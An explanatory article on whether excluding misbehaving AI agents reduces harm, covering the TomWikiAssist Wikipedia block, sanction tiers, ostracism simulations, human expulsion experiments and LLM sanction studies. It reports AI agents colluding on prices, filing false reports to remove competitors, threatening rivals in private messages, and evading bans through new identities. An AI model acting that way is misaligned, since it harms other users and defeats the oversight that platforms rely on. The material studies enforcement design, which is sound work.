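# Risks of excluding misbehaving AI agents

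## What it means to exclude an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on other systems, people or other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its instructions. When an agent breaks the rules of a place it shares with others, the owner of that place, the other agents in it or the company that supplies the model can exclude the agent, which means cutting it off. People disagree about whether exclusion reduces harm.

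Most of the agents that companies ran in mid-2026 rarely dealt with strangers. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found mainly internal productivity tools and narrow customer-service agents. But some agents do operate in shared spaces. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to shop for them through Mastercard. Coding agents write tools that other agents get from public directories. Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that 2.6 million agents registered there in the first weeks. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who looked for the people behind about 1.5 million of its agents and found only about 17,000. Meta bought the site in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

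Places like these have rules of conduct, called norms, for the agents in them. A flag is a judgement, by a detector, a person or another agent, that an agent has broken a norm.

In an everyday example from Wikipedia, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing articles in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the volunteers who review every new article recognised machine-written text and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging channels. An editor blocked the account. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent, which went by "Tom", used its page to answer questions and then to file a complaint against an editor. Tom then lost access to that page too, and posted about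 the events on its own blog and on Moltbook. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote, in a line that 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quoted.

Even in this simple case, it is not entirely clear which norm was broken. The Wikipedian mainly cites a rule against using AI to write new articles from scratch. Gizmodo attributes the block to unapproved bot scripts, a reason Tom's own blog post called "Fair". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that later the same month, editors extended the rule on AI-generated text to existing articles.

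### What counts as exclusion

Exclusion means ending or restricting an agent's ability to interact with others, temporarily or permanently, whatever the motive. For example, a Wikipedia block is exclusion even though the site's policy is to use blocks to prevent damage and disruption, not to punish anyone.

Exclusion can also be partial. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes three tiers of exclusion for agents that collude, such as pricing agents that jointly keep prices high. It adapts the penalties that governments and development banks use against cartels.

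1. Soft exclusion: the agent keeps working, but away from high-value dealings. It may have only a few permitted counterparties, or a sandboxed market, or a place in a probationary pool, and it comes under closer scrutiny.
2. Hard exclusion: the platform removes the agent for a fixed period or a fixed number of interactions.
3. Permanent debarment: the platform bars repeat or severe violators for good.

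A platform can move an agent up the tiers after repeated violations, or as it becomes more confident that a violation took place. Idowu and colleagues offer this as a design, not an experimental result, and real sanctions fit it loosely. Their human precedents include two World Bank debarments, of two years and four and a half years, which would count as hard exclusion here even though they are called debarments. Tom's block differs from these because it had no end date, though Wikipedia's administrators can lift such a block whenever they think it is no longer appropriate.

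Unlike exclusion, other penalties leave the agent in contact with everyone. A fine makes an offence more expensive, and the equivalent for an agent that learns from rewards is a deduction from its reward. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude without any agreement. The researchers added a penalty for prices above the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty rose and came close to zero when the penalty was large, without any program being removed from the market.

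Losing a single tool is also usually narrower than exclusion. For example, an agent that can no longer make payments can still send messages. The distinction is less clear when the tool is a communication channel. Idowu and colleagues class the disabling of communication channels as a "capability sanction", separate from the three tiers. But an agent that loses its only channel can no longer reach its counterparties, so it makes sense to call that exclusion. A low trust score can also exclude an agent if enough other agents stop choosing it.

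An excluded agent normally keeps running with its goal, memory and remaining tools intact, as Tom did. Much of the argument against exclusion starts from that fact. Exclusion differs in this way from shutdown, which stops the program, and it differs from retraining, which changes how the model behaves and need not interrupt its contact with anyone.

### Who excludes, and what they exclude

A platform can exclude an AI agent by cutting off its access. The agent's peers can exclude it through ostracism, with each refusing to deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sketches a version of ostracism for AI agents in which each counterparty reduces the offender's standing in proportion to a verified breach, then restores it once the offender has made amends. The model is a human hunting band in which even the lowest-status members could ostracize an accomplished hunter named Cephu until he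 rejoined the band. It is unclear how far this applies to software, since *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later behavior.

The model's provider can cut off access to the model, which affects the agent wherever it is working. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google says it responds to misuse of its model Gemini or its coding tool Antigravity by disabling only that service, and only after a warning. Google said this after it had mistakenly suspended a developer's entire account, which it blamed on its anti-hijacking systems and not on anything the developer had done with AI. Although the account belonged to a person and not an agent, the case shows that one sanction can remove access to many services when they share a login. A provider also can't always stop an agent by cutting off its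 model. OpenClaw works with whichever model the user chooses, so an operator who loses access to one can try another.

Then there is the matter of what exactly the sanction hits. "Tom" was a name for at least four things:

- a running copy, which is one live process with its own context (Reid and colleagues call this an instance, and the same design can run as many instances at once)
- an account, TomWikiAssist
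- a model, Claude, on which a great many unrelated agents also run
- an operator, whom The Wikipedian tried to contact without success

Wikipedia's block stopped the account and left the other three alone.

Excluding an AI agent can mean closing its account, isolating its machine, or banning its model or owner, and these measures have different effects. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up a laboratory in which each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, at the request of someone who was not its owner, Ash disabled its own email client to protect a secret. If a platform wanted to exclude Ash for that, closing its Discord account would leave it running and able to appear elsewhere. Cutting its virtual machine off from the network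 would isolate only that copy. Banning every agent that runs on Kimi K2.5 would also remove Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, which had no part in the incident. Banning Ash's owner would cover any agent he started later, provided that someone could tell it was his.

That last condition is hard to meet, which partly explains the interest in agent registries. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes a Meta executive who described the company's purchase of Moltbook as establishing a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

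### Two hard cases

A platform can exclude an agent without removing it by letting it keep posting but showing its posts to nobody. The account still works, and the agent gets no notice and may keep posting for weeks. This is exclusion by the definition above, because interaction requires another party. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of competing language-model agents in which the only penalty was outright removal, lists reduced visibility among the richer penalties that later work could try. But reducing visibility to zero is no milder than removal, at least for posts.

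Secretly hiding an agent's messages excludes it only partly if its votes, purchases or edits still take effect, because it can affect others through them. The agent can also still read, so others can influence it. An operator who does not know about the sanction cannot be deterred by it, and the agent cannot respond to a rejection if nothing in its input shows it.

The other case is a banned agent whose operator starts a copy with identical parameters under a new name an hour later. It is unclear whether the agent is still excluded. Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a distinct entity, so by their definition the copy has never broken a rule. The copy may also differ from the original in what it remembers. Agents on OpenClaw keep their instructions, persona and memory in text files, so the operator can give the copy its predecessor's whole history or only the instructions.

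Whether a new copy of a banned AI agent violates the ban depends on what was banned. If it was only the account, the copy is free to act through a new one. If the operator was banned, any message the copy sends for that operator is a violation. Wikipedia's banning policy, written for human editors, takes the second approach. A site ban forbids editing "via any account", and administrators also block any new account opened to get round the ban, as a "reincarnation" of the old one. The policy also covers a new account that repeats a banned editor's behaviour in the same context and seems to exist only for that purpose. A similar rule for AI agents could cover an identical copy without anyone having to prove who runs it.

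A nearly identical copy would be a harder case. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who tries to reset the reputation of a sanctioned "Model A" by replacing it with "Model A.1", in which one per cent of the parameters have shifted. They call it a fundamental open question how much a sanctioned agent must change before it becomes a new one.

### The two arguments

The case against exclusion has four premises and a conclusion.

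1. Flags are often wrong, and accusers sometimes abuse them, so exclusion removes agents that broke no norm.
2. Excluded agents come back under new identities.
3. Excluded agents move to places where oversight is weaker, and the harm continues there.
4. Rejection, or the label of offender, makes agents behave worse.
5. So exclusion does not reliably reduce harm.

All four premises are claims about how often something happens, and each is at least somewhat plausible at first. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* suggests weighting reports against direct rivals differently from reports against distant agents, since rivals have something to gain. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), on the economics of reputation in markets for AI agents, notes that where anyone can create an identity without permission, a controller can abandon an agent and replace it at relatively low cost. Tom at least changed places,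 posting on its blog and on Moltbook. Premises 2 and 3 can both be true of one offender, because an operator can run several copies at once.

The conclusion still holds even if many exclusions work. It concerns total harm across all places, so a drop in harm on one platform does not refute it if that harm has moved elsewhere.

The case for exclusion is shorter.

1. An agent that cannot interact with others cannot harm them.
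2. The threat of exclusion deters other agents and their operators from breaking norms.
3. So exclusion reduces harm.

Excluding an AI agent can have two effects, which *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, calls containment and deterrence. Either effect could justify exclusion without the other. The protocol's sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges, and finally bans. When an agent keeps no memory between tasks, or its operator does not respond, the protocol relies on containment alone.

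If "cannot interact" means that an agent cannot interact anywhere, then exclusion contains it almost by definition. A ban from one platform contains it less fully, and the two sides disagree mostly about how much less.

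## How exclusion can reduce harm

A ban that only partly contains an agent can still be worthwhile if it deters others who might misbehave. Criminologists call containment "incapacitation". A burglar in prison cannot break into houses, even if he still wants to.

Incapacitation works regardless of what the agent knows or wants. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2010) gives the example of a sensor network in which a node starts breaking the communication protocol because its hardware has failed. Threats cannot repair the node, so the only benefit of excluding it is that its errors stop affecting the neighbours that no longer deal with it. An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks is in roughly the same position.

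Deterrence also requires someone who knows about the threat and can act on it. This could be the agent, if the rule is in its instructions, or the operator. That party must also lose enough from exclusion. Idowu and colleagues describe the core logic of sanctions as imposing losses that exceed the benefits of the offence, and because platforms don't catch everyone, the loss has to be larger still. If an offence is worth 10 to an operator and the platform catches one offender in four, a ban deters the operator only if they lose more than 40 from it. An operator who can open a new account for free loses far less than that.

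Incapacitation prevents more harm the more offenders a platform removes, but deterrence that works very well leaves almost no offenders to remove. An outside observer who sees very few bans might therefore be looking at excellent deterrence or hardly any enforcement.

### Ostracism in a network of agents

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues used a mathematical model and a large set of simulations to work out how much agents could achieve by ostracism alone, with no platform owner to ban anyone. Their agents are simple programs with fixed habits, not language models. They counted only violations and deliberately ignored what might motivate the agents, so their work is mostly a study of incapacitation.

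The agents form a network with fixed links, and linked agents are neighbours. An agent that wants to deal with a stranger has to find a path to one. It asks a neighbour for the names of that neighbour's neighbours, picks one, and asks it the same question, continuing until it settles on a partner. The agents in between are intermediaries. The two agents at the ends of the path then interact, and each takes an action that the norm permits or forbids. In a file-sharing network, for example, the norm might set a maximum file size.

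An agent can respond to a violator in four ways:

- Avoid: it refuses to interact with an agent that it knows to be a violator.
- Block: it gives no names to a known violator that asks it for partners.
- Protect: it leaves known violators out of the names that it gives to anyone else.
- Inform: when it is the victim of a violation, it shows the intermediaries on the path what happened.

The researchers call an agent that does all four "full blocking". In this model, informing cannot be used to report a violation that never took place. The original message passed through the intermediaries in encrypted form, so when a victim reveals the contents, the intermediaries can encrypt them again and check that the result matches.

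Their example is an information-sharing forum with 100 agents and 500 links. Each link has two ends, so an agent has ten neighbours on average. Ten agents are violators. Five are spammers that always send forbidden content, and the other five send it now and then, when they think they can get away with it.

Suppose 100 agents include ten violators, and an agent's only response to being cheated is to stop dealing with the violator. Each violator can then cheat each of the other 99 agents at most once, so the ten can commit at most 10 × 99 = 990 violations.

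If every agent uses full blocking, a violator runs out of partners to cheat much sooner. When it cheats a distant partner, the victim informs the intermediaries on the path between them, which always include one of the violator's neighbours. That neighbour then stops suggesting partners to the violator and stops suggesting the violator to others, so the violator has in effect lost one of its ten links. It can cheat once per neighbour, so the ten violators together can cheat at most 10 × 10 = 100 times.

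Both figures are upper limits, so actual violations could be far fewer. They also depend on violators policing one another, which spammers are unlikely to do. If only the 90 honest agents enforce the norm, the researchers put the upper limits on violations against those 90 at 900 and roughly 90.

The maximum drops from 990 to 100 only if agents avoid, block, protect and inform. If they do everything except inform, a clever violator can start with distant victims and leave its neighbours until last. The neighbours never hear about the earlier violations, so they keep passing its requests along. If agents avoid and inform but don't block or protect, the intermediaries know about the violator but still help it find partners. In both cases the maximum stays at 990.

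Under full blocking, the number of offences a violator can commit depends on how many neighbours it has. On an online platform where any agent can message any other, each violator has 99 neighbours, so the ceiling is back at 990. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues therefore regard plain avoidance as sufficient in densely connected networks, where recording and disclosing every violation adds nothing.

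#### What the simulations found

In an open system some agents won't enforce anything, so the researchers also simulated mixed populations. They ran 552,960 simulations, 20 for each of 27,648 combinations of settings, with between 10 and 200 agents and between 10 and 200 rounds. Enforcers and violators each made up 10, 30 or 50% of the agents. The rest were "meek" agents, which followed the norm but dealt with anybody and reported nothing. Enforcers always avoided known violators, and depending on the setting they also blocked, protected or informed. In half of the combinations, violators defended themselves by remembering which agents had informed on someone and avoiding them.

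The outcome was the violation rate, meaning forbidden actions per violator per round.

| Change | Average fall in the violation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Enforcers rise from 10% to 50% of agents | 17.79 |
| Random network instead of a tree | 13.37 |
| Enforcers protect | 7.37 |
| Enforcers block | 3.05 |
| Enforcers inform | 0.26 |

Because informing had a surprisingly small effect, the paper also split the results by run length. When there were fewer rounds than agents, informing cut the violation rate by 1.15 points. When there were more rounds than agents, it raised the rate by 0.40 points. At the start nobody knows who the violators are, and informing exposes them quickly. But an agent that informs also exposes itself as an enforcer. In a long run, the violators eventually identify all the enforcers and then cheat the agents that don't enforce. The paper suggests informing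 only trusted agents, or informing only in the early rounds.

Trees did poorly because of the same leak. A tree is a branching hierarchy with exactly one route between any two agents, so the agents near the trunk handle most of the traffic and hear most of the reports. In the team's earlier experiments, only enforcers used what they heard, and trees did best. In the 2010 simulations, violators listened too, and one near the trunk could learn whom to avoid. Random networks did best, but small-world and scale-free networks, which resemble real social networks, were within 0.64 points of them, so the choice of network mattered mainly because trees did badly.

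The one exception is when the designer controls every agent except those at the tips of the branches, in which case the paper recommends a tree. A platform owner is roughly in this position, because its servers carry every message. The owner can do the blocking and protecting for everyone, and a user can report a violation privately without revealing itself to other violators. That seems to be an advantage of central exclusion over ostracism.

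All of these results come from a setting that favours exclusion. Anyone can check objectively whether an action broke the norm, and nobody can fake a report. The links are fixed and no new agents join, so an ostracised agent can't return under another name. Harm outside the network isn't counted. This setting makes the first three premises of the case against exclusion false, so the results are best read as showing what exclusion could do if those problems were solved.

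Even here exclusion can hurt bystanders. If one enforcer is the only connection between two parts of the network, its refusal to pass on a violator's name can cut honest agents off from each other. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also leave open why a selfish agent would enforce anything when it must spend resources remembering who did what. Experiments with people can test whether anyone enforces and whether the threat changes anyone's behaviour.

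### Expulsion experiments with people

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Each player divides some money between a private account and a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally among all the players. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by free-riding, which means giving nothing and still taking a share of what the others give.

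In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had 128 students at Brown University play a public goods game in groups of 16. Each player received ten experimental dollars in each of 15 periods. Every dollar a player put into a shared pool paid 20 cents to each of the 16 members, so the group received $3.20 in total but the contributor got back only 20 cents.

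Without expulsion, contributions fell, as they usually do in these games, from 67% of players' money in the first period to 31% in the third and 8% in the last.

In the expulsion version, the players saw what everyone had given and then voted on whom to remove. If at least half of the current members voted against someone, that person spent the remaining periods in a second group, which had half the income and no votes. Voters paid a small fee for each successful vote. If all the players cared only about money and knew this about each other, nobody would pay to expel anyone, so the threat of expulsion would not be credible.

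In the expulsion game, most groups expelled between one and four people. Every expelled player was either the lowest contributor or the second-lowest, removed together with the lowest. In sessions where students played the ordinary game first, contributions in the expulsion game started at 83% and reached about 98% by the twelfth period. Other students played the expulsion game twice, and in their second game every remaining member contributed the maximum from the tenth period to the thirteenth.

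Some of the higher giving must come from incapacitation, since removing the worst free-riders raises a group's average by itself. But three findings suggest that deterrence was the larger part. Giving was already higher in the first period, before anybody had left. Players also treated votes as warnings, and those who stayed in the group gave an estimated 40 cents more in the next period for each vote against them. In the last period, with no vote to follow, giving fell sharply, so the remaining players were evidently willing to free-ride and had been holding back while they could still be voted out.

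The second game is the most striking because its groups cooperated almost fully while expelling only 1.25 people on average, which is the result good deterrence should produce.

Even counting the expelled players, average earnings were higher in all 12 expulsion games than in any of the four ordinary ones. But expulsion also lost the groups some contributions. Most expelled players had given something in the period before the vote, and those who had were giving about six dollars out of ten, which would have been worth $1.20 per period to each of the other members. Cinyabuguma and colleagues also think that relying on the threat of expulsion kept the players from learning to trust each other, which would explain why cooperation collapsed once the threat was gone.

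No expelled player returned in that experiment, and most soon gave nothing. This is weak evidence about their character, because their group was too small for giving to be profitable.

*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) tested a form of exclusion that let people return. Its 216 participants played in groups of four, with new partners in every round. Each player had ten points per round to keep or give to the group, and the researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally. Everyone played six rounds of each of three versions of the game. One version had only these basic rules. In the second, a player could also send a note about one current partner to that person's next group. The third allowed the same notes, but the new group could then exclude one member for a single round if at least two players voted for it. The excluded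 player earned nothing in that round.

Participants gave an average of 17.5 out of 60 points in the ordinary game, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and ostracism. The last figure counts every excluded player as giving zero. Giving declined from round to round in the first two games and rose in the third.

Ostracism reduced group earnings at first, because a group of three had fewer contributors and the researchers multiplied its pool by 1.5 instead of 2. Group earnings in the ostracism game overtook those in the other two games only in the sixth and last round. Someone who stopped the experiment after three rounds might have concluded that exclusion lowers earnings.

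Players who returned from exclusion gave 2.86 points more in the round after it than in the round before it, while players who had not been excluded raised their giving by 0.26 points over the same period. After most rounds, the returning players gave about as much as everyone else. Exclusion may not explain all of the increase, because the excluded players were mostly low givers with plenty of room to improve, and giving was rising in the game anyway. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that a short exclusion with a clear way back can improve conduct. It doesn't settle how people react to rejection in general, and Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which excluded people became less helpful.

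The experiment had no game with ostracism but without gossip, so it can't show what ostracism does by itself. The two seem to depend on each other, much as informing and blocking did in the network model. Groups used the notes to decide whom to exclude, and the worse the notes about a player, the more likely the next group was to exclude that player. No group excluded its highest contributor.

Exclusion probably incapacitates AI agents as it did these players, since an agent without access to a group can't take from it. Whether it would also deter them is less certain. These players wanted money, understood the threat, and had nowhere better to go. They also kept the same code letter throughout a game, so a bad reputation stayed with them. An AI agent's operator may well want money too, and may be a better target for the threat than the agent, but operators can often get their agents a new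 identity without the bad reputation.

### Sanctions among language models

Researchers have had language models play similar games, usually with fines and rewards instead of expulsion. The results are much less encouraging than those from games with people.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to give. In the group with sanctions, it received 20 more tokens. It could keep these, spend one to give another member one token, or spend one to take three tokens from another member. The design follows an experiment in which people gradually moved to the group with sanctions and ended up giving nearly everything.

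Some models did about as well as people. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, against 18.3 for the human players, and chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Llama's agents cooperated even though they were rarely punished, so it's hard to say whether the threat of punishment played any role.

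Several models trained to reason at length before answering did badly. The o1-mini agents gave 5.4 tokens on average and mostly avoided the group with sanctions. In one explanation, o1-mini cited the lack of enforcement as a reason to contribute nothing. This can be read as bad news about reasoning models, but it is also how a deterrable agent would think. Deterrence could in principle work better on an agent that calculates than on one that cooperates out of habit. The experiment doesn't test this, because the agents could choose the group without sanctions.

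A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), tested the threat more directly by comparing games with and without a punishment stage. In the human experiment it uses as a benchmark, punishment raised giving in the final round by about 12 tokens. With language models, giving fell slightly at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

These results call for some caution, because small changes to an experiment can greatly affect its outcome. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports several such games played by twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Changing the order in which the instructions listed two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested are also old, dating from 2024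 and early 2025.

Language models may also be reluctant to punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed which rules they should live by. Over 30 runs, they proposed many penalties, all for an overseer or the simulation software to apply. They never proposed that an agent should punish another at its own expense. If that is typical, a platform can't count on its agents to ostracise anybody, at least when doing so would leave them worse off.

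Central enforcement has done better. *Institutional AI* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated market where each seller decides how much to produce. Sellers can collude by jointly producing less, which keeps prices high. With no rule against this, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. With only a rule against collusion in the agents' prompts, 44.4% did, and GPT-5 Mini on average colluded more than it did without the rule. Adding monitoring and sanctions, including fines, reduced the share of runs with severe collusion to 5.6%. Each condition had 90 runs across six model configurations.

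The rule in this market had a large effect when it was enforced and very little otherwise. This is probably the best evidence here that sanctions can change what AI agents do. One plausible reason the public goods games turned out differently is that they left punishment to the agents, who punished rarely or erratically, while the market had an enforcer that always acted.

None of these experiments let anyone expel an agent, but *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested a rule that removed any agent as soon as another agent reported it. In a simulated fishery, the rule removed bad agents faster than good ones when the bad agents ran on models fine-tuned on harmful data. It failed in the other two environments, where bad agents used it against their competitors.

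### When exclusion pays

It helps to put the considerations for and against exclusion into one sum. Suppose someone has flagged an agent, and the platform can either exclude it or do nothing. Let

- p be the chance that the flag is right
- h be the harm that the agent will do if it is a real offender and stays
- r be the share of its activity that continues anywhere after exclusion, whether on the same platform under a new name or somewhere else
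- m be how harmful that continuing activity is relative to before, so that m = 1 means equally harmful
- c be the loss from removing a good agent
- D be the harm by others that the exclusion deters.

If the flag is right, exclusion prevents harm h but leaves harm r·m·h in its place, which saves h·(1 − r·m). If the flag is wrong, exclusion costs c. Weighting each case by its probability and adding deterrence, exclusion reduces total harm if

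p·h·(1 − r·m) + D > (1 − p)·c

For example, using invented numbers, let p = 0.8, h = 10, r = 0.5, c = 5 and D = 0. Then four in five flags are correct, half of the offender's activity continues, and nobody else is deterred.

First suppose m = 1.5, meaning that what continues is 50% more harmful than before. Then r·m = 0.75 and the left side is 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2. The right side is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so exclusion gives a net gain of 1.

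If m is instead 2.5, then r·m = 1.25, so the offender does more harm after exclusion than it would have done by staying. The left side is 0.8 × 10 × (−0.25) = −2, and subtracting the same 1 for wrong flags gives a net loss of 3 from exclusion. Exclusion breaks even at m = 1.75.

At m = 1.5, exclusion reduces net harm as long as p is above two thirds. If exclusion stopped the agent completely, so that r = 0, it would do so with p just above one third, even though most flags would then be wrong. Once r·m reaches 1, exclusion can reduce net harm only by deterring others, even if every flag is correct. At m = 2.5, it would have to prevent more than 3 units of harm by others, nearly a third of what the offender would have done by staying.

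The experiments with people fit this fairly well. The groups in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' study seem to have gained mostly through D. Much of that gain came from the threat of exclusion, so D is best understood as the total harm that an exclusion policy deters, divided by the number of agents it excludes. D is very large in a group that expels one or two people and keeps nearly everyone else honest. The returning players in Feinberg and colleagues' study show that m can be below 1. Everyone whom a group shut out was back a round later, so r was high, but they behaved better than before. Full return doesn't weaken the case for exclusion if the returning agents have improved.

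D can also be negative. An exclusion shows other offenders what the platform can detect, and they may use this to hide better, much as the violators in the network model learned to recognise enforcers.

The harm h should be net of any good the agent does, because even the free-riders at Brown often gave something. Using averages can also overstate the saving if the most harmful agents are the most likely to continue. Suppose there are two real offenders. One would do 2 units of harm, and exclusion stops it completely. The other would do 18 and carries on as before. On average h is 10 and r·m is 0.5, so the estimated saving is 5 per agent. The true saving is 1 per agent, because exclusion prevents only 2 of the 20 units of harm.

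## Wrong flags and false accusations

Much of that sum depends on p, the chance that a flag is right. It is easy to overestimate p because a detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the agents it flags.

Suppose 10,000 agents use a platform and 1% of them misbehave. The platform's detector catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 offenders, along with 198 of the 9,900 honest agents, who are false positives. If the platform excludes all 293 flagged agents, only about a third of those it excludes did anything wrong.

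The detector does badly here because there are so many honest agents it can wrongly flag. If 10% of the agents misbehaved, it would produce 950 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so 84% of its flags would be right. If half of them misbehaved, 98% would be right. The share of agents that misbehave, or base rate, therefore matters about as much as the quality of the detector, and a platform usually doesn't know the base rate.

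In the last section's invented figures, an offender that stays does 10 units of harm and the loss of a good agent does 5. Bans would therefore prevent 950 units of harm if they completely stopped all 95 offenders, but the 198 mistaken bans would do 990 units of harm. The platform would have to cut its rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.24% for four in five flags to be right.

Frequent checks produce more wrong flags. If the platform ran the detector every week and its errors were independent, about 65% of honest agents would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, an honest agent that looks suspicious one week probably looks suspicious the next, so the detector would wrongly flag fewer agents but flag them repeatedly.

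A second reviewer helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the detector's. Such a reviewer, with the same error rates as the detector, would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only four of the 198 wrong ones, so 96% of the confirmed flags would be right. If the reviewer is the same model as the detector and looks at the same evidence, it will probably repeat most of the detector's mistakes.

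All of this assumes that whoever raises the flag is at least trying to get it right. A competitor may not be.

### When agents report their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt let language-model agents police each other in three simulated environments. Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds.

- Marketing: 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on a social network. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
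- Chatbots: the simulation pairs up 16 to 64 agents, and both members of a pair answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- Fishing: four to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish per round, and the remaining fish breed. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

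Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers made bad agents in two ways. Some ran on a model fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code. That material had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fish, but narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave much more widely. Their good counterparts ran on the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code.

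Other bad agents had no special training but got one of three hostile prompts. The mildest was an instruction to win at all costs. A stronger one included a hint that they could get rid of competitors through the enforcement system, and the strongest was an explicit instruction to use reports for this. Four kinds of bad agent in three environments made 12 settings.

Any agent could report another and give a reason. The only penalty was a ban, after which the agent earned nothing. Everyone could see which agents the platform had banned, but not who had reported them.

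Under the simplest mechanism, described in the last section, a single unchecked report removes its target. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote down their reasons, including one that reported a competitor's product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The environment's instructions mentioned that a report could lead to a ban, but nobody had told or trained these agents to exploit that.

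Agents in those two environments can benefit from false reports because removing one rival helps them about as much as removing another. If a marketing agent is removed, its votes become available to all the others, whether or not its advertisements were honest.

In the fishery, it matters which agents are excluded. The lake can grow back at most 225 fish per round, while 20 agents could ask for 2,000. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 fish every round threatens all the others, including the selfish ones, so a selfish agent has good reason to report the greediest fishers. Most of the fine-tuned bad agents' reports in the fishery were accurate, which explains why the rule worked better there than in the other two environments.

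A shared resource does not reliably keep reports honest. The fishery did worst when the bad agents had a hostile prompt instead of bad training. Even those told only to win at all costs reported others indiscriminately, and most agents were gone within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt think the fine-tuned agents adapted their reports to their interests, while the prompted ones followed an aggressive instruction even when it hurt them. That is plausible, though agents' stated reasons are only a partial guide to why they act.

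The agents above ran on Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, and fine-tuned agents running on GPT-OSS-120B showed much the same main pattern. More bad training data led to more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference, so a platform probably can't prevent false reports just by keeping its markets small.

The bad agents occasionally used private messages too. A few threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third party. Such messages were rare, but they would be a problem for any mechanism that treats several reports as independent evidence.

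### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms that rely on reports from other agents and remove any agent found guilty. The mechanisms differ in how much weight they give a report.

- Naive: any report removes its target.
- Checked: a small language model looks at the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reason given in the report. It removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
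- Backfire: this works like Checked, except that if the checker rejects a report, the mechanism removes the agent that filed it.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and the checker looks only at targets against which there is enough weight of suspicion.
- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but false reports cost more reputation, and each one costs more than the last.

The checker is deliberately small, with 0.6 billion parameters against 80 billion for the agents it judges, because running a large model on every report would be too expensive for a big platform. Under Checked, an agent can exploit this by filing false reports until the checker wrongly accepts one, since there is no penalty for a rejected report.

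RepVote gives each agent the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld and f is the number that the checker has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and a false one. When it reports someone, its reputation is added to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the checker examines the target, the reputations of everyone who contributed go up or down, and the score returns to zero. So one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but one report from an agent with a worse record is not.

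EscRepVote changes the denominator to

3 + v + k·(1 + 2 + … + f)

and uses k = 3. The first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine.

An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50 under RepVote and (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 3 + 6) = 0.23 under EscRepVote. Two reports of weight 0.50 would trigger a check, but it would take three of weight 0.23.

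The difference is much larger when the agent tries to repair its reputation. To get back to 2/3, it needs three more valid reports under RepVote (four in total) and 17 more under EscRepVote (18 in total).

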